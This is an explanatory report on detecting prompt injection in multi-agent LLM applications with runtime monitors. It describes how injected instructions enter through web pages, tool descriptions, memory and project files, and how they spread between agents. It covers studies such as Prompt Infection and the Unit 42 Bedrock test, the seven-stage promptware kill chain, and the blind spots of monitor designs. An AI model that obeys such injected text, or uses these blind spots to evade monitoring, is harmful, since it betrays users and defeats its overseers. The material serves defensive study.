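# Detecting prompt injection in multi-agent LLM applications through runtime monitoring

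## Agents, prompt injection and what runtime monitoring means

In a prompt injection attack on software that relies on a large language model (LLM), an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them instead of what the developer and the user asked for. The problem has grown because developers now give models tools that send email, spend money and change files, and often connect several models so that one passes its results to the next. One defence is runtime monitoring, in which a separate component, the runtime monitor, watches the application while it runs and raises an alarm or blocks an action when it finds signs of an attack.

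### The agent loop

The word "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. In most agents, a language model works in a loop, choosing tool calls and reading their results until the task is done.

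In an invented example, a user asks a travel planner for four days in Lisbon in May on a budget of 900 euros. The planner's model writes a line or two of reasoning (flight prices come first) and then a tool call, which names a tool (flight search) and supplies its arguments (the dates and the airport). Ordinary software runs the search and appends the result, called the observation, to the text the model has already read. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next piece of reasoning and its next call, repeating the cycle until it produces an itinerary.

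*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) sets out this pattern and defines the agent's context at any step as all its earlier observations and actions plus the newest observation. A "thought" also counts as an action, but it changes only the context. For question answering, the agent could search Wikipedia, look up a string on a page, or finish with an answer, so giving a wrong answer was about the worst it could do. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), a paper on an injection detector, lists inboxes, payments, source code and patient records among the things that agents now handle. It defines a trajectory as the ordered record of one run, with the tool, stated reasoning, arguments and observation recorded for each step, a definition that most monitoring work could share.

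Each observation stays in the context, so a web page that the planner reads at step two can still affect step nine. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on agent software, describes this as a strength of the loop because an observation that contradicts the agent's expectation can redirect the run without outside help. An attacker who controls an observation can redirect the run in the same way.

### Three ways of joining agents

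A multi-agent application divides the work among several agents. The travel planner might have a researcher that reads web pages about Lisbon, a booking agent that compares and reserves flights and hotels, and a writer that composes the itinerary. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi et al., 2025), a monitoring framework for such applications, includes a trip planner among its seven test applications.

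*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorts multi-agent applications by how control moves between the agents, and argues that this arrangement changes what a monitor can conclude. The simplest arrangement is a fixed pipeline, called round robin, in which the researcher always runs first, then the booking agent, then the writer. Because the order never changes, a monitor can trace an unexpected result to a particular part of the pipeline, most likely the last agent to run or the one before it. Small errors can still build up from one round to the next without any single step looking odd.

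A central orchestrator is an agent that reads the request and chooses which agent runs next, instead of following a fixed order. It might send the researcher back for cheaper hotels or skip the researcher altogether. Because harmless runs vary in this way, an unusual order of steps is only weak evidence of prompt injection. A bad decision by the orchestrator also spreads through the application, even if every other agent does its job correctly.

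The orchestrator may also keep a shared memory, or ledger, in which agents leave plans and intermediate results. *Magentic-One* (2024) describes such a system, in which an orchestrator directs four other agents that operate tools such as web browsers, file browsers and computer terminals. In the travel planner, a false entry about a hotel could remain in the ledger for several rounds before the booking agent acts on it. He et al. conclude that a monitor for such a system has to track the shared memory over time as well as the messages.

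### Why injection is possible

Most software keeps instructions and data apart. A database that receives a parameterised query, for example, treats the user's input as a value and can never run it as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a retrieved web page as one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and predicts what comes next. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'".

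If a hotel's page contains a sentence telling AI assistants to recommend that hotel above all others, the sentence enters the researcher's context along with the room prices. Developers can mark retrieved text as data, and David C acknowledges that this makes attacks harder, but the marks are also text, which the model may ignore. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) finds that tool outputs typically return to the context with no explicit trust marking. Chu calls the result "principal trust inversion". The intended order of authority is developer, operator, user and then environment, but most agents implicitly give text from the environment high trust.

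David C thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully fix prompt injection. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel, a researcher who contributes to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), made much the same case at a conference in June 2026. Fogel argued that no reliable mechanism enforces different privileges for system prompts, user queries and retrieved content. If the model cannot enforce those differences, something outside it has to monitor what it does.

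On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, given a text to translate, instead followed instructions in the text to ignore the translation task and print a set phrase. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", a phrase a Twitter user had already written that May. He based the name on SQL injection, a database attack that parameterised queries prevent. Willison hoped for a model interface with separate slots for instructions and data, but added in April 2023 that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

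In all of this, the attacker was the person typing. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that somebody else could attack by placing instructions in material that a model was likely to retrieve. They demonstrated the attack against Bing's GPT-4 chat and code-completion engines, and called it indirect prompt injection. The older form, in which the malicious instruction arrives in the user's own input, is now called direct prompt injection.

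### Monitoring, training and design

Monitoring competes with, and usually sits beside, two other kinds of defence.

One defense is to train the model to resist injections. Developers use reinforcement learning for this, and some teach the model an explicit order of precedence among sources of instruction. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that searches for injections that work on the company's browser agent. When it finds a new class of injections, OpenAI trains updated models against it, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most known attempts to extract secrets from ChatGPT conversations fail because the model refuses. It also describes a second mechanism for cases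 where the model does not refuse.

The other approach is to design the application so that untrusted text cannot trigger a dangerous action, however the model interprets it. CaMeL, which the Frontier Model Forum cites as an example, turns the user's request into a program in a restricted, Python-like language. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where every value came from and enforces security rules. In a travel planner built this way, a hotel's web page could supply a price or an address but could not add a payment to the plan. These guarantees do not depend on anyone recognising an attack. They do make the application less flexible, and the Forum doubts that fixed controls alone can strike the right balance between security and usefulness. Fogel described attacks that a simpler restriction, an allow-list, had made easier because it already included the commands the attacker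 needed.

A runtime monitor does not change the model's training or the application's permissions. Some monitors sit inside the live loop and can pause the agent or veto its next action, while others only read the log. Pinjari and Saint-Germain designed theirs to need only the log, so it works with any agent whose tool calls are recorded, including agents on closed commercial models, but it cannot stop an action. Monitoring has an advantage over changing the training or the permissions because it can produce evidence while an attack is still taking shape. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so failed tool calls may reveal them early. The Forum nonetheless advises against relying on detection alone, and I know of no source here that disagrees.

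These defences overlap in practice. OpenAI's second mechanism, Safe Url, is a design rule that works by monitoring. It detects when an agent is about to send information from the conversation to a third party, then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transmission.

### Detecting the text and detecting the behaviour

Suppose the hotel's page contains a hidden instruction to email the traveller's passport number to an outside address. A monitor could examine the page and flag the instruction, or it could ignore the page and flag the booking agent's email to an address that has no part in the trip. These are different detection problems. If the agent reads the instruction but does not follow it, only the first monitor should raise an alert.

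*AgentDrift* (Pinjari, 2026) presents a dataset built around this difference. It contains 12,536 synthetic trajectories, and each of their 71,024 steps has one of four labels: benign, injection point (the malicious text enters), hijacked (the action serves the attacker's goal), or failed injection (the agent read the injection but did not follow it). The dataset also includes harmless runs whose legitimate content resembles an attack. The language model that helped screen the data mistook these runs for attacks.

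Agents often resist injections. Pinjari and Saint-Germain cite an earlier benchmark, InjecAgent, in which an agent running on GPT-4 followed the injected instructions in roughly a quarter of cases. A detector that perfectly identified injected text on that benchmark would raise about four alarms for every run the attacker hijacked. The other three would be useful to an operator who wants to know about every attempted attack, but a nuisance to one who only wants to know about successful attacks.

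Text detection can act before the agent has done anything, but David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase without limit. Classifiers that judge meaning have trouble too. OpenAI gives the example of a 2025 attack, written as a routine follow-up about staff restructuring, that worked in half of the tests against ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, intermediary classifiers do not usually catch attacks this well developed, because the task has become as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

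Behaviour detection depends much less on the attacker's wording, but it needs a standard for what the agent should have been doing and a visible change in the agent's behaviour. If the hotel's page only causes the researcher to report a false price, the planner may make the same tool calls as usual. When the evidence is the harmful action itself, a monitor that reads only completed steps raises the alarm after the email has been sent.

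### How to read the scores

Researchers score detectors by testing them on a mix of attacked and harmless runs and counting four outcomes. Solomon and colleagues use test sets of 200 runs, half of which contain a failure. The counts below are invented for a test set of the same size.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacked runs | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) |
| 100 harmless runs | 10 (false positives) | 90 (true negatives) |

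Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 80 / 100 = 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags, here 10 / 100 = 0.10. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 80 / 90 = 0.89. It falls when attacks are rarer than in the test set. Accuracy is the share of all runs that the detector judges correctly, here 170 / 200 = 0.85.

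F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.84

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays low if either one is low, but it can still make a poor monitor look good. On this evenly split test set, a useless monitor that flags every run has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. An F1 of 0.70 on such a test set is therefore a poor result.

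The counts also depend on what the researchers call an attack. Pinjari and Saint-Germain treat only compromised runs as positives, so an alarm on a resisted injection is a false positive. The same alarm would be a true positive for a detector of malicious text. Recall and false positive rates may therefore not be comparable between papers that define attacks differently, even when the figures look similar.

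Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless runs. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attacked run scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. If three attacked runs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless runs score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the attacked run scores higher in 11 of the 12 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.92. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

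AUROC includes thresholds that no operator would choose, such as one that flags half of all harmless runs. Some researchers therefore report recall at a 5% false positive rate. They set the threshold so that 5% of harmless runs trigger an alarm, then measure the share of attacks that do. In the invented test set, this means raising the threshold until false positives drop from 10 to 5. If the detector then catches 62 attacks instead of 80, its recall is 0.62. Even at that setting, a travel planner that handles 1,000 harmless requests a day would trigger about 50 false alarms.

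## How injected instructions enter an application and spread between agents

An attacker can reach an agent through any text in its context, and the user's request is usually only a small part of that text. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, lists retrieved documents, tool outputs, memory and replies from other agents among the places where an indirect injection can appear. Under the vendor policies it summarises, text from these sources has no authority.

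### Entry routes

Direct injection requires only access to the input box. Solomon and colleagues tested three of its effects on multi-agent applications. To exhaust resources, they made an agent's model answer in a format the surrounding software could not parse, so the agent ran longer and used far more tokens. To spread misinformation, they attached false statements to the user's request, and the agent reasoned from them. They also planted a conditional backdoor tied to an agent's identity, such as its name. Once the condition was met, that agent began to act for the attacker and affected the whole application's output.

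These effects leave different traces. Exhaustion shows up in running time and token counts, so a monitor can detect it without reading any of the text. Misinformation may leave the steps and timing unchanged, so the evidence is mostly in the wording. The backdoor may not change the agents' behaviour until its condition is met.

Instructions in a user's message may come from an attacker rather than the user. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) analysed 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, including an attack on Microsoft Copilot that entered through a parameter in a web link. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes ordinary businesses using the same technique to skew recommendations. Microsoft found 50 cases, from 31 companies, of "Summarize with AI" links that, with one click, wrote a favourable note about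 the company into the memory of the user's assistant.

In indirect injection, the user's own request often brings the attacker's text into the application. The incidents that Brodt and colleagues analysed involved web pages, emails, calendar invitations, code repositories and text hidden in images. One planted page can affect everyone whose agent reads it, but McHugh (2026) points out in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* that a document has no effect if no search returns it. In EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, one long email repeated its instructions under many topic headings, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it for queries on different subjects.

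Khodayari and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, scanned 1.2 billion web addresses and found that about 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that browsers do not display, such as headers, comments and metadata, where people rarely notice them. A monitor therefore needs the text that the agent received, because a screenshot of the page would omit most of the injections.

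Tool descriptions are a less obvious route for injected instructions. Before an agent can call a tool, its model has to read what the tool does and which arguments it takes. If the tool comes through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and services, an outsider may have written that description. Damianakis and Psounis rank MCP descriptions at the bottom, with web pages, but rank the developer's own tool definitions high. Check Point Research found security weaknesses in 40% of 10,000 MCP servers it reviewed, though that figure isn't limited to poisoned descriptions.

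Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor also load certain project files at the start of every session and treat them as authoritative. A poisoned file in a shared project can compromise the agent of anyone who opens the project. Like a tool description, such a file can reach the model before the first tool call without appearing as an observation, so a monitor that reads only observations will miss it.

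Stored memory lets an injection outlast the session it arrived in. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two forms. In the weaker form, the injected text stays in a document or mailbox until a query retrieves it. Solomon and colleagues tested this form by poisoning the document database behind a real-estate application. In the stronger form, the text is in a long-term memory that the application adds to every conversation, so the attacker does not need a matching query.

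Check Point Research demonstrated a gradual injection attack on an agent called OpenClaw. A user with no special privileges sent the agent a series of ordinary messages on Discord, a chat service, which gradually filled its memory with notes that the agent trusted. Eventually the agent put this user's requests above its own rules and ran a malicious command that it had refused before the messages began. A filter that judges one message at a time would see little evidence of such an attack.

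McHugh records persistence separately from delivery, because an attacker may write to memory by one route long before an agent reads the entry by another. A monitor that finds a malicious entry in memory must still trace how it got there.

### Crossing from one agent to another

Suppose only the researcher in the travel planner reads web pages and only the booking agent can spend money. To trigger a purchase, an attacker who plants text on a hotel's site must get that text from the researcher to the booking agent.

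The simplest way for a planted instruction to spread between agents is in a message. The researcher summarises the page, and the summary may repeat the instruction. If it does, the booking agent receives the instruction in the same form as the researcher's legitimate findings, even if the researcher did not obey it.

Injected instructions can spread between agents without a message, through shared memory such as the planner's ledger. They can also spread across applications through tool results, when one agent saves a file or opens a ticket that another agent's tool later returns. AgentHopper, a December 2025 demonstration in Brodt and colleagues' collection, spread between coding assistants through the code repositories they worked on. A monitor that records only messages would have no record linking the agents in either case.

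Delegation can give an attacker access to tools that the first agent lacks. McHugh describes an authorised test of an account-management application in which the attack reached another agent through an ordinary handoff, with a conventional database attack inside a tool argument. McHugh argues that a detector for chat text and a detector for database attacks would each miss half of the attack.

### Prompt Infection and the tests that followed

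Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested whether an injected instruction could copy itself along a chain of agents. The instruction, planted in an email, PDF or web page, directed each agent to drop its own task, carry out a part of the attack suited to its tools and pass the text on. A reader agent opened the document first, followed by agents with roles such as strategist, summariser, editor and writer. They ran the chains on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo with 120 user instructions, and compared this attack with an injection that passed a command to the next agent but did not replicate further.

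The attacks' success depended on how much of each other's messages the agents could read. With a shared message history, the self-replicating attack usually did better than the comparison attack at scams, spreading malicious links and manipulating content. Its success rate was 13.92% higher on GPT-4o, and it was 209% more effective on GPT-3.5. When agents received only part of earlier agents' message history, self-replicating attacks succeeded about 20% less often, because a single agent that failed to pass the text on broke the chain. The comparison attack had difficulty spreading beyond two agents.

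Data theft was harder because it required compromising a reader, a database agent and a coding agent in turn. In systems with a shared history and more than three agents, the simpler attack did better than the self-replicating one by 8.48% on average. Lee and Tiwari suggest that copying the full text at every step gave the agents more chances to make a mistake.

The paper also concludes that GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 at recognising injections, because GPT-4o ignored the injection in 66% of failed self-replicating attacks, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5. These percentages exclude successful attacks, so they do not show how often either model resisted. Overall, attacks failed more often on GPT-3.5, but many of those failures were garbled copies, errors or inaction. This suggests that a more capable model can also spread injections more reliably.

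In another experiment, Lee and Tiwari simulated a town of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs. They compromised one agent at the start by overriding its system prompt. Each agent recalled three memories at a time, chosen by recency, relevance and an importance score that a language model assigned. When the injected text was also written to manipulate its own importance score, so that agents would be more likely to recall it, it reached all 10 agents by turn 4.7 and all 50 by about turn 11. Without that manipulation, the number of infected agents soon fell to zero.

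These were simulations on models that are now old. Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, a study by the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested a commercial service, Amazon Bedrock Agents. The target was a sample application for managing energy use, with one supervisor and three specialist agents. Posing as ordinary users, the researchers worked out how the application routed requests and got the supervisor to describe the other agents. They then had the supervisor forward their instructions unaltered to a chosen agent. The agent for solar panels revealed the gist of its own instructions and filed a fraudulent ticket for a refund and credits, and the agent for peak loads described its tools.

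The injected instructions did not have to replicate themselves to spread, because the supervisor's job was already to delegate tasks to other agents. The researchers developed the attacks with Bedrock's guardrail and pre-processing stage switched off. When they enabled the guardrail, it stopped every attack they had demonstrated, and they found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. This result does not show how well the guardrail would stop attacks written to evade it.

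### The promptware kill chain

In security, a kill chain is the sequence of stages in an attack, from first entry to final damage. Brodt and colleagues describe a seven-stage kill chain for what they call promptware, meaning prompts that behave like malware when a model processes them.

| Stage | What happens | Does it need connected agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The injected text enters the model's context | No |
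| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model to do something it would otherwise refuse | No |
| Reconnaissance | The compromised model looks for files, tools and other agents | No, though other agents add targets |
| Persistence | The text survives in memory or stored documents | No |
| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | No |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches another agent, user, application or device | Only for movement between agents |
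| Actions on objective | The application leaks data, spends money or runs code for the attacker | No |

Attackers can skip or combine stages. They don't need a jailbreak if they inject a request that the model would carry out anyway. A booking agent that sends emails all day has not been trained to refuse one more, so a monitor that looks for signs of jailbreaking may find none. Command and control, however, requires a lasting foothold and an application that fetches text from the internet. Attackers achieved it through prompts alone in only two of the 36 cases. In one of them, an instruction stored in ChatGPT's memory made it repeatedly fetch new commands from a GitHub page.

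Attacks have grown longer. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, but 7 of 12 did in 2024, as did 15 of 21 in 2025 and January 2026. In total, 22 attacks reached at least four stages and none went past five, although the paper's abstract gives the total as 21 or more and its introduction gives it as 15 or more. The collection consists of prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by security researchers, so it is better evidence of what attackers can do than of how often they do it.

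Eleven of the 36 cases involved lateral movement, but Brodt and colleagues classify only one, Prompt Infection, as movement between agents in the same application. The other ten spread through channels such as outgoing email, code repositories or an agent's broad permissions on the device. Evidence that injections spread between agents inside one application therefore comes mainly from controlled tests such as Lee and Tiwari's and Unit 42's. The evidence that they spread between separate applications and users is broader.

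### What a compromised run looks like

The same injection can produce very different trajectories. In a full hijack, the agent abandons the user's task and works for the attacker from then on. Solomon and colleagues produced a version of this with a malicious web server whose pages lured an agent into following one deceptive link after another. In a multi-agent application, every agent in the chain can be hijacked, as in Lee and Tiwari's Prompt Infection, where agents with different roles all ran the same instruction. The final output may still look normal, since an attack can have the last agent leave the injected text out of its answer to the user, as Lee and Tiwari's did.

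In a partial hijack, the agent takes one or two steps for the attacker and then returns to its task. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a payment scam that fits this pattern. The scam's website posed as software documentation and presented a $3 licence fee as the fix for a coding error. After payment, the site displayed a fake key, so an agent could carry on with its coding task as if it had solved a routine problem. Most steps in such a run are legitimate, so a monitor that averages over all of them may dilute the signal from the payment.

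Delayed execution separates the injection from its effect. Some developers have the agent fix its plan before it reads any untrusted text, so that the text cannot add new tool calls. Brodt and colleagues describe a way around this defense, in which the injected text leaves a conditional instruction in the orchestrator's context and a later message from the user triggers it. An attack on Google Assistant that began with a calendar invitation used this method to operate smart-home devices. When the harmful call happens, the most recent input is a harmless message from the user. If the instruction was stored in long-term memory, that session's log may not contain the original injection.

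When an agent resists an injection, the malicious text stays in the record but no harmful action follows. That may end the attack if the agent works alone, but in a group, the text can remain in a shared history for the next agent to read. Lee and Tiwari found that a shared history allowed an infection to continue in this way.

Some attacks fail even when the model doesn't resist them. In Lee and Tiwari's tests, some agents copied the injection incompletely, applied the user's request to the attack text or produced errors. A monitor that looks for unusual behaviour might raise an alarm on such a run, even though the attacker gained nothing.

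### Injections on live websites

Khodayari and colleagues provide the most detailed count of injections on the public web. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 web archive for 3,963 telltale phrases, then checked the matches using grouping rules and manual review. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected devices brought the total to 15,387. The true number is probably higher, because a phrase search misses attacks with unfamiliar wording.

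Most of these injections do not attempt theft. Site operators had placed 80.6% of those in the archive on their own sites. About 4,000 of the full set were meant to protect content, 3,000 to identify AI bots, and 1,500 to manipulate someone's reputation. The most common template only makes a model output random numbers. More than half of the initial matches in the archive were not injections. Google's scans of Common Crawl also produced false matches, and many of the matches were research papers and security articles. A monitor that flags familiar injection phrases would also raise false alarms when an agent reads about security.

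Google repeated its scan on several versions of the archive and found that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but most of these were crude and looked like experiments or pranks. Google found no significant number of attacks using the more advanced methods that researchers had published. It reported the rise only in relative terms, and the scan did not cover most social media.

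Check Point Research reports a steeper increase in data from its own detection products. Detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, reaching nearly 1% of everything it observed, while the rate for short ones stayed broadly stable. Check Point interprets this as a sign of indirect injection, because long prompts usually contain retrieved pages or documents. That is plausible, but length is only a proxy for indirect injection, and the figures count detections, not successful attacks. The report also cites a count of about 15,300 planted injections, but this comes from Khodayari and colleagues and is not a second measurement.

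The two campaigns Zscaler found are better evidence of criminal intent. Besides the payment scam, it found a site impersonating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text that presented the fake site as the authoritative one. The attackers had filled both sites with search keywords so that agents would find them. The wallet in the payment scam had received money, but in larger amounts than the scam requested. Zscaler suspects the money came from earlier attacks, so the payments do not show that this scam worked on any agent.

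### How often the attacks succeed

Zscaler tested the payment scam on 26 models in a sandbox, using an agent that had a payment tool and no spending limit. No real money was involved. Four models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each misjudged the fake DeBank site once, under different conditions, but no model did so when it also had the real site to compare. These results count the models that failed, not the share of attempts that worked.

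Khodayari and colleagues measured how often models complied with injections in web pages. They had 13 models summarise pages containing injections from their collection, using four page formats and 5,200 trials. At worst, smaller models reading plain text complied in 8% of trials. Compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure, which gives the model clues about where the text came from. A capable attacker with a specific target should be more successful, since these injections were written by site owners, many were simple, and summarising a page gives an agent few chances to do harm.

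Most attacks in prompt-injection competitions also fail. Damianakis and Psounis compiled the entries from two public competitions and found that about 2% of distinct submissions achieved their goal. Attackers can keep trying, though, so a low success rate per attempt offers limited protection. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and defenders can block repeat offenders.

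The Zscaler and Khodayari tests predate the newest models, which may have higher or lower rates. Both tests also cover only a single agent or model, so neither measures how often a successful injection goes on to compromise another agent.

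## What a runtime monitor records and where it sits

A monitor can detect only what shows up in the data it receives. In a travel-planning application, for example, a monitor that receives the arguments of tool calls can detect that the booking agent is emailing a passport number to an outside address, but one that receives only running times and token counts can't distinguish that email from any other. Anyone building a detector therefore has to decide which events to record and where in the application to collect them.

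### The event log

Solomon and colleagues designed LumiMAS's log to work with any platform for building multi-agent applications, and tested it on two, CrewAI and LangGraph. The log reduces a run to seven types of event:

| Event | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Application-Started | The user's input, the models in use, and the application's agents, tasks and tools |
| Agent-Started | The agent's identity, task description, private memory and shared context |
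| LLM-Call | The model's input and output, duration, token counts and reasoning cycle |
| Tool-Usage | The tool's name, input and output, and how often this agent has used it |
| Agent-Finished | The agent's output, duration and tally of tools |
| Application-Ended | The final result and total token use |
| Error-Event | The agent's identity and the text of the error |

The table below is an invented log of that passport theft, which begins with a hidden instruction on a hotel's page. It gives times in seconds from the start and omits the writer's events.

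| Time | Event | Agent | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Application-Started | | Request for four days in Lisbon on 900 euros |
| 0.1 | Agent-Started | Researcher | Task: find a hotel |
| 2.4 | LLM-Call | Researcher | 800 tokens in, 60 out; decides to open a hotel's page |
| 3.0 | Tool-Usage | Researcher | Page reader returns prices and the hidden instruction |
| 6.1 | LLM-Call | Researcher | 3,300 tokens in, 200 out; summary repeats the instruction |
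| 6.2 | Agent-Finished | Researcher | One tool call, 6.1 seconds |
| 6.3 | Agent-Started | Booking agent | Task: reserve the hotel; context includes the summary |
| 8.4 | LLM-Call | Booking agent | 1,000 tokens in, 70 out; decides to reserve |
| 9.0 | Tool-Usage | Booking agent | Reservation tool returns a confirmation |
| 10.9 | LLM-Call | Booking agent | 1,100 tokens in, 90 out; decides to send an email |
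| 11.3 | Tool-Usage | Booking agent | Email tool sends the passport number to an outside address |
| 13.1 | LLM-Call | Booking agent | 1,200 tokens in, 40 out; reports the reservation |
| 13.2 | Agent-Finished | Booking agent | Two tool calls, 6.9 seconds |

A person reading this log could follow the whole attack, from the page reader's output to the email. LumiMAS's detectors use much less detail. For each agent's turn, the software computes 35 numbers, including durations, gaps between reasoning cycles, token counts, tool failures, output lengths and repeated actions. The booking agent's turn lasted 6.9 seconds, during which it called the model three times and used two different tools. The turn used 3,300 input tokens and 200 output tokens, a ratio of 16.5. No tool failed, so the tool success rate is 1.

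In a harmless run, the booking agent might reserve the same hotel and email the confirmation to the traveller. All of those figures could be identical, because none of the 35 features records who received the email. The features are better suited to detecting exhaustion attacks.

LumiMAS also uses a small language model to turn the text of each model output into an embedding of 384 numbers. The log includes tool results, but LumiMAS does not embed them, so the hotel's hidden instruction affects the embeddings only if it changes what an agent writes.

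An autoencoder, a model trained to rebuild the features of normal runs, then scores both sets of features. Solomon and colleagues report an average decision time of about 0.06 seconds, excluding the wait for the data. An agent's total duration and final output length are not known until it finishes. In the invented run, the booking agent finishes 1.9 seconds after sending the email, so an alarm at that point could stop the writer but would be too late to prevent the theft.

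In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 90 studies and found that logging methods capture individual model and tool calls more consistently than exchanges between agents. Fewer methods record an agent's reasoning or the permissions that govern its actions. A log might therefore show that a booking agent sent an email but not whether it had permission to. Wang and colleagues also point out that an analyst needs to know which agents took part in an exchange and how they were related, as well as what happened at both ends. LumiMAS does not record messages as separate events. A researcher agent's summary appears once as its output and again in the booking agent's context, and the monitor has to connect the two.

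### The execution graph

SentinelAgent makes those connections explicit by representing a run as a directed graph, in which agents and tools are nodes, and messages and tool calls are edges. An agent's node records its role, system prompt and declared capabilities, and a tool's node records the limits on its inputs and outputs. Each edge has a timestamp and contains the message, or the call's arguments and response, along with any recorded reasoning.

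The software builds two versions of the graph. Before the application runs, it uses the application's configuration to build a static graph of every permitted interaction. During the run, it builds a dynamic graph of the interactions that occur. If the travel planner's researcher called the email tool, the dynamic graph would gain an edge that the static graph lacks. According to He and colleagues, real applications often do not enforce permissions on tools, so the call might well succeed.

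In the invented log, though, the booking agent is allowed to send email and every edge is permitted, so the evidence has to come from labels on the graph. A node's label records whether an agent or tool behaved as its role requires. An edge's label records whether an interaction carried hostile content or changed a task without authority. The researcher's message to the booking agent and the email call should both get warning labels.

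Labeling whole paths lets a monitor flag sequences whose individual steps look harmless. He and colleagues define an attack path as a part of the graph whose structure and content match a known pattern of risk, such as an injection that passes through an orchestrator and ends in unsafe code execution. A language model proposes risky paths from the agents' capabilities and permissions, and security experts revise them. He and colleagues chose this method because they concluded that treating every path outside the predicted normal ones as an attack would raise too many false alarms. An attack that nobody anticipated may therefore match none of the risky paths, although its individual nodes and edges can still trigger an alarm.

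How much a monitor can detect from the graph's shape depends on how developers connect the agents. In a fixed pipeline, a missing or extra edge is easy to spot, but gradual corruption of the content doesn't change the shape, so the monitor must also check intermediate outputs. With a central orchestrator, the monitor must build the graph during the run and judge whether each delegation makes sense for the task. Agents working in parallel may rely on conflicting information without exchanging any message that shows the conflict.

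With a shared ledger, the only connection between the researcher and the booking agent may be an edge into the ledger and an edge out of it, possibly several rounds apart. A monitor that records who wrote an entry but not who read it would miss the edge out of the ledger.

### Six vantage points

LumiMAS and SentinelAgent both depend on records from the software that runs the agents. A monitor can also sit elsewhere in the application, and its position affects both what it can observe and whether it can stop an action.

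| Position | What it can observe | What it misses | Can it block in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between user and model | The user's request and the model's reply | Retrieved pages, tool calls and messages between agents | Yes for a malicious request; too late for actions taken before the reply |
| At each tool call | The tool, its arguments and the returned observation | Actions outside the tool channel, and false claims that change no call | Yes, before the tool runs |
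| On messages between agents | The text, sender and recipient | Influence through shared memory, files or tool results | Yes, if it holds the message until the check ends |
| Over the finished log | All recorded steps together | Anything the application did not log | No |
| Inside the model | The model's internal numerical state as it processes text | What the tools do afterwards | Yes, if the check ends before the call runs |
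| In the operating system | Processes, files and network connections | The purpose of an action and, usually, its content | Sometimes; some controls block and others only record |

A filter between user and model would probably miss the passport theft because the user's request for a Lisbon trip is innocent, the hotel's page bypasses the filter, and the final itinerary can look normal. A check at the tool call is more likely to catch it because it receives the recipient's address before the email is sent. However, according to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), *AgentSpec*, *Progent* and similar rule systems typically inspect the pending call and, at most, a flag set earlier in the session. Such a rule can limit the size of a payment, but it will miss a theft spread across several calls that are each allowed.

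A tool-call monitor can also check only the actions that pass through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent can act and shows which of them a control would check under eight designs, including one with no control. Many companies put a gateway between the tools and the harness, the software that runs the agent's loop. The basic gateway reliably checks only one of the 15 paths, tool calls sent over HTTP. If the developer also routes local tool servers through the gateway, it reliably checks three.

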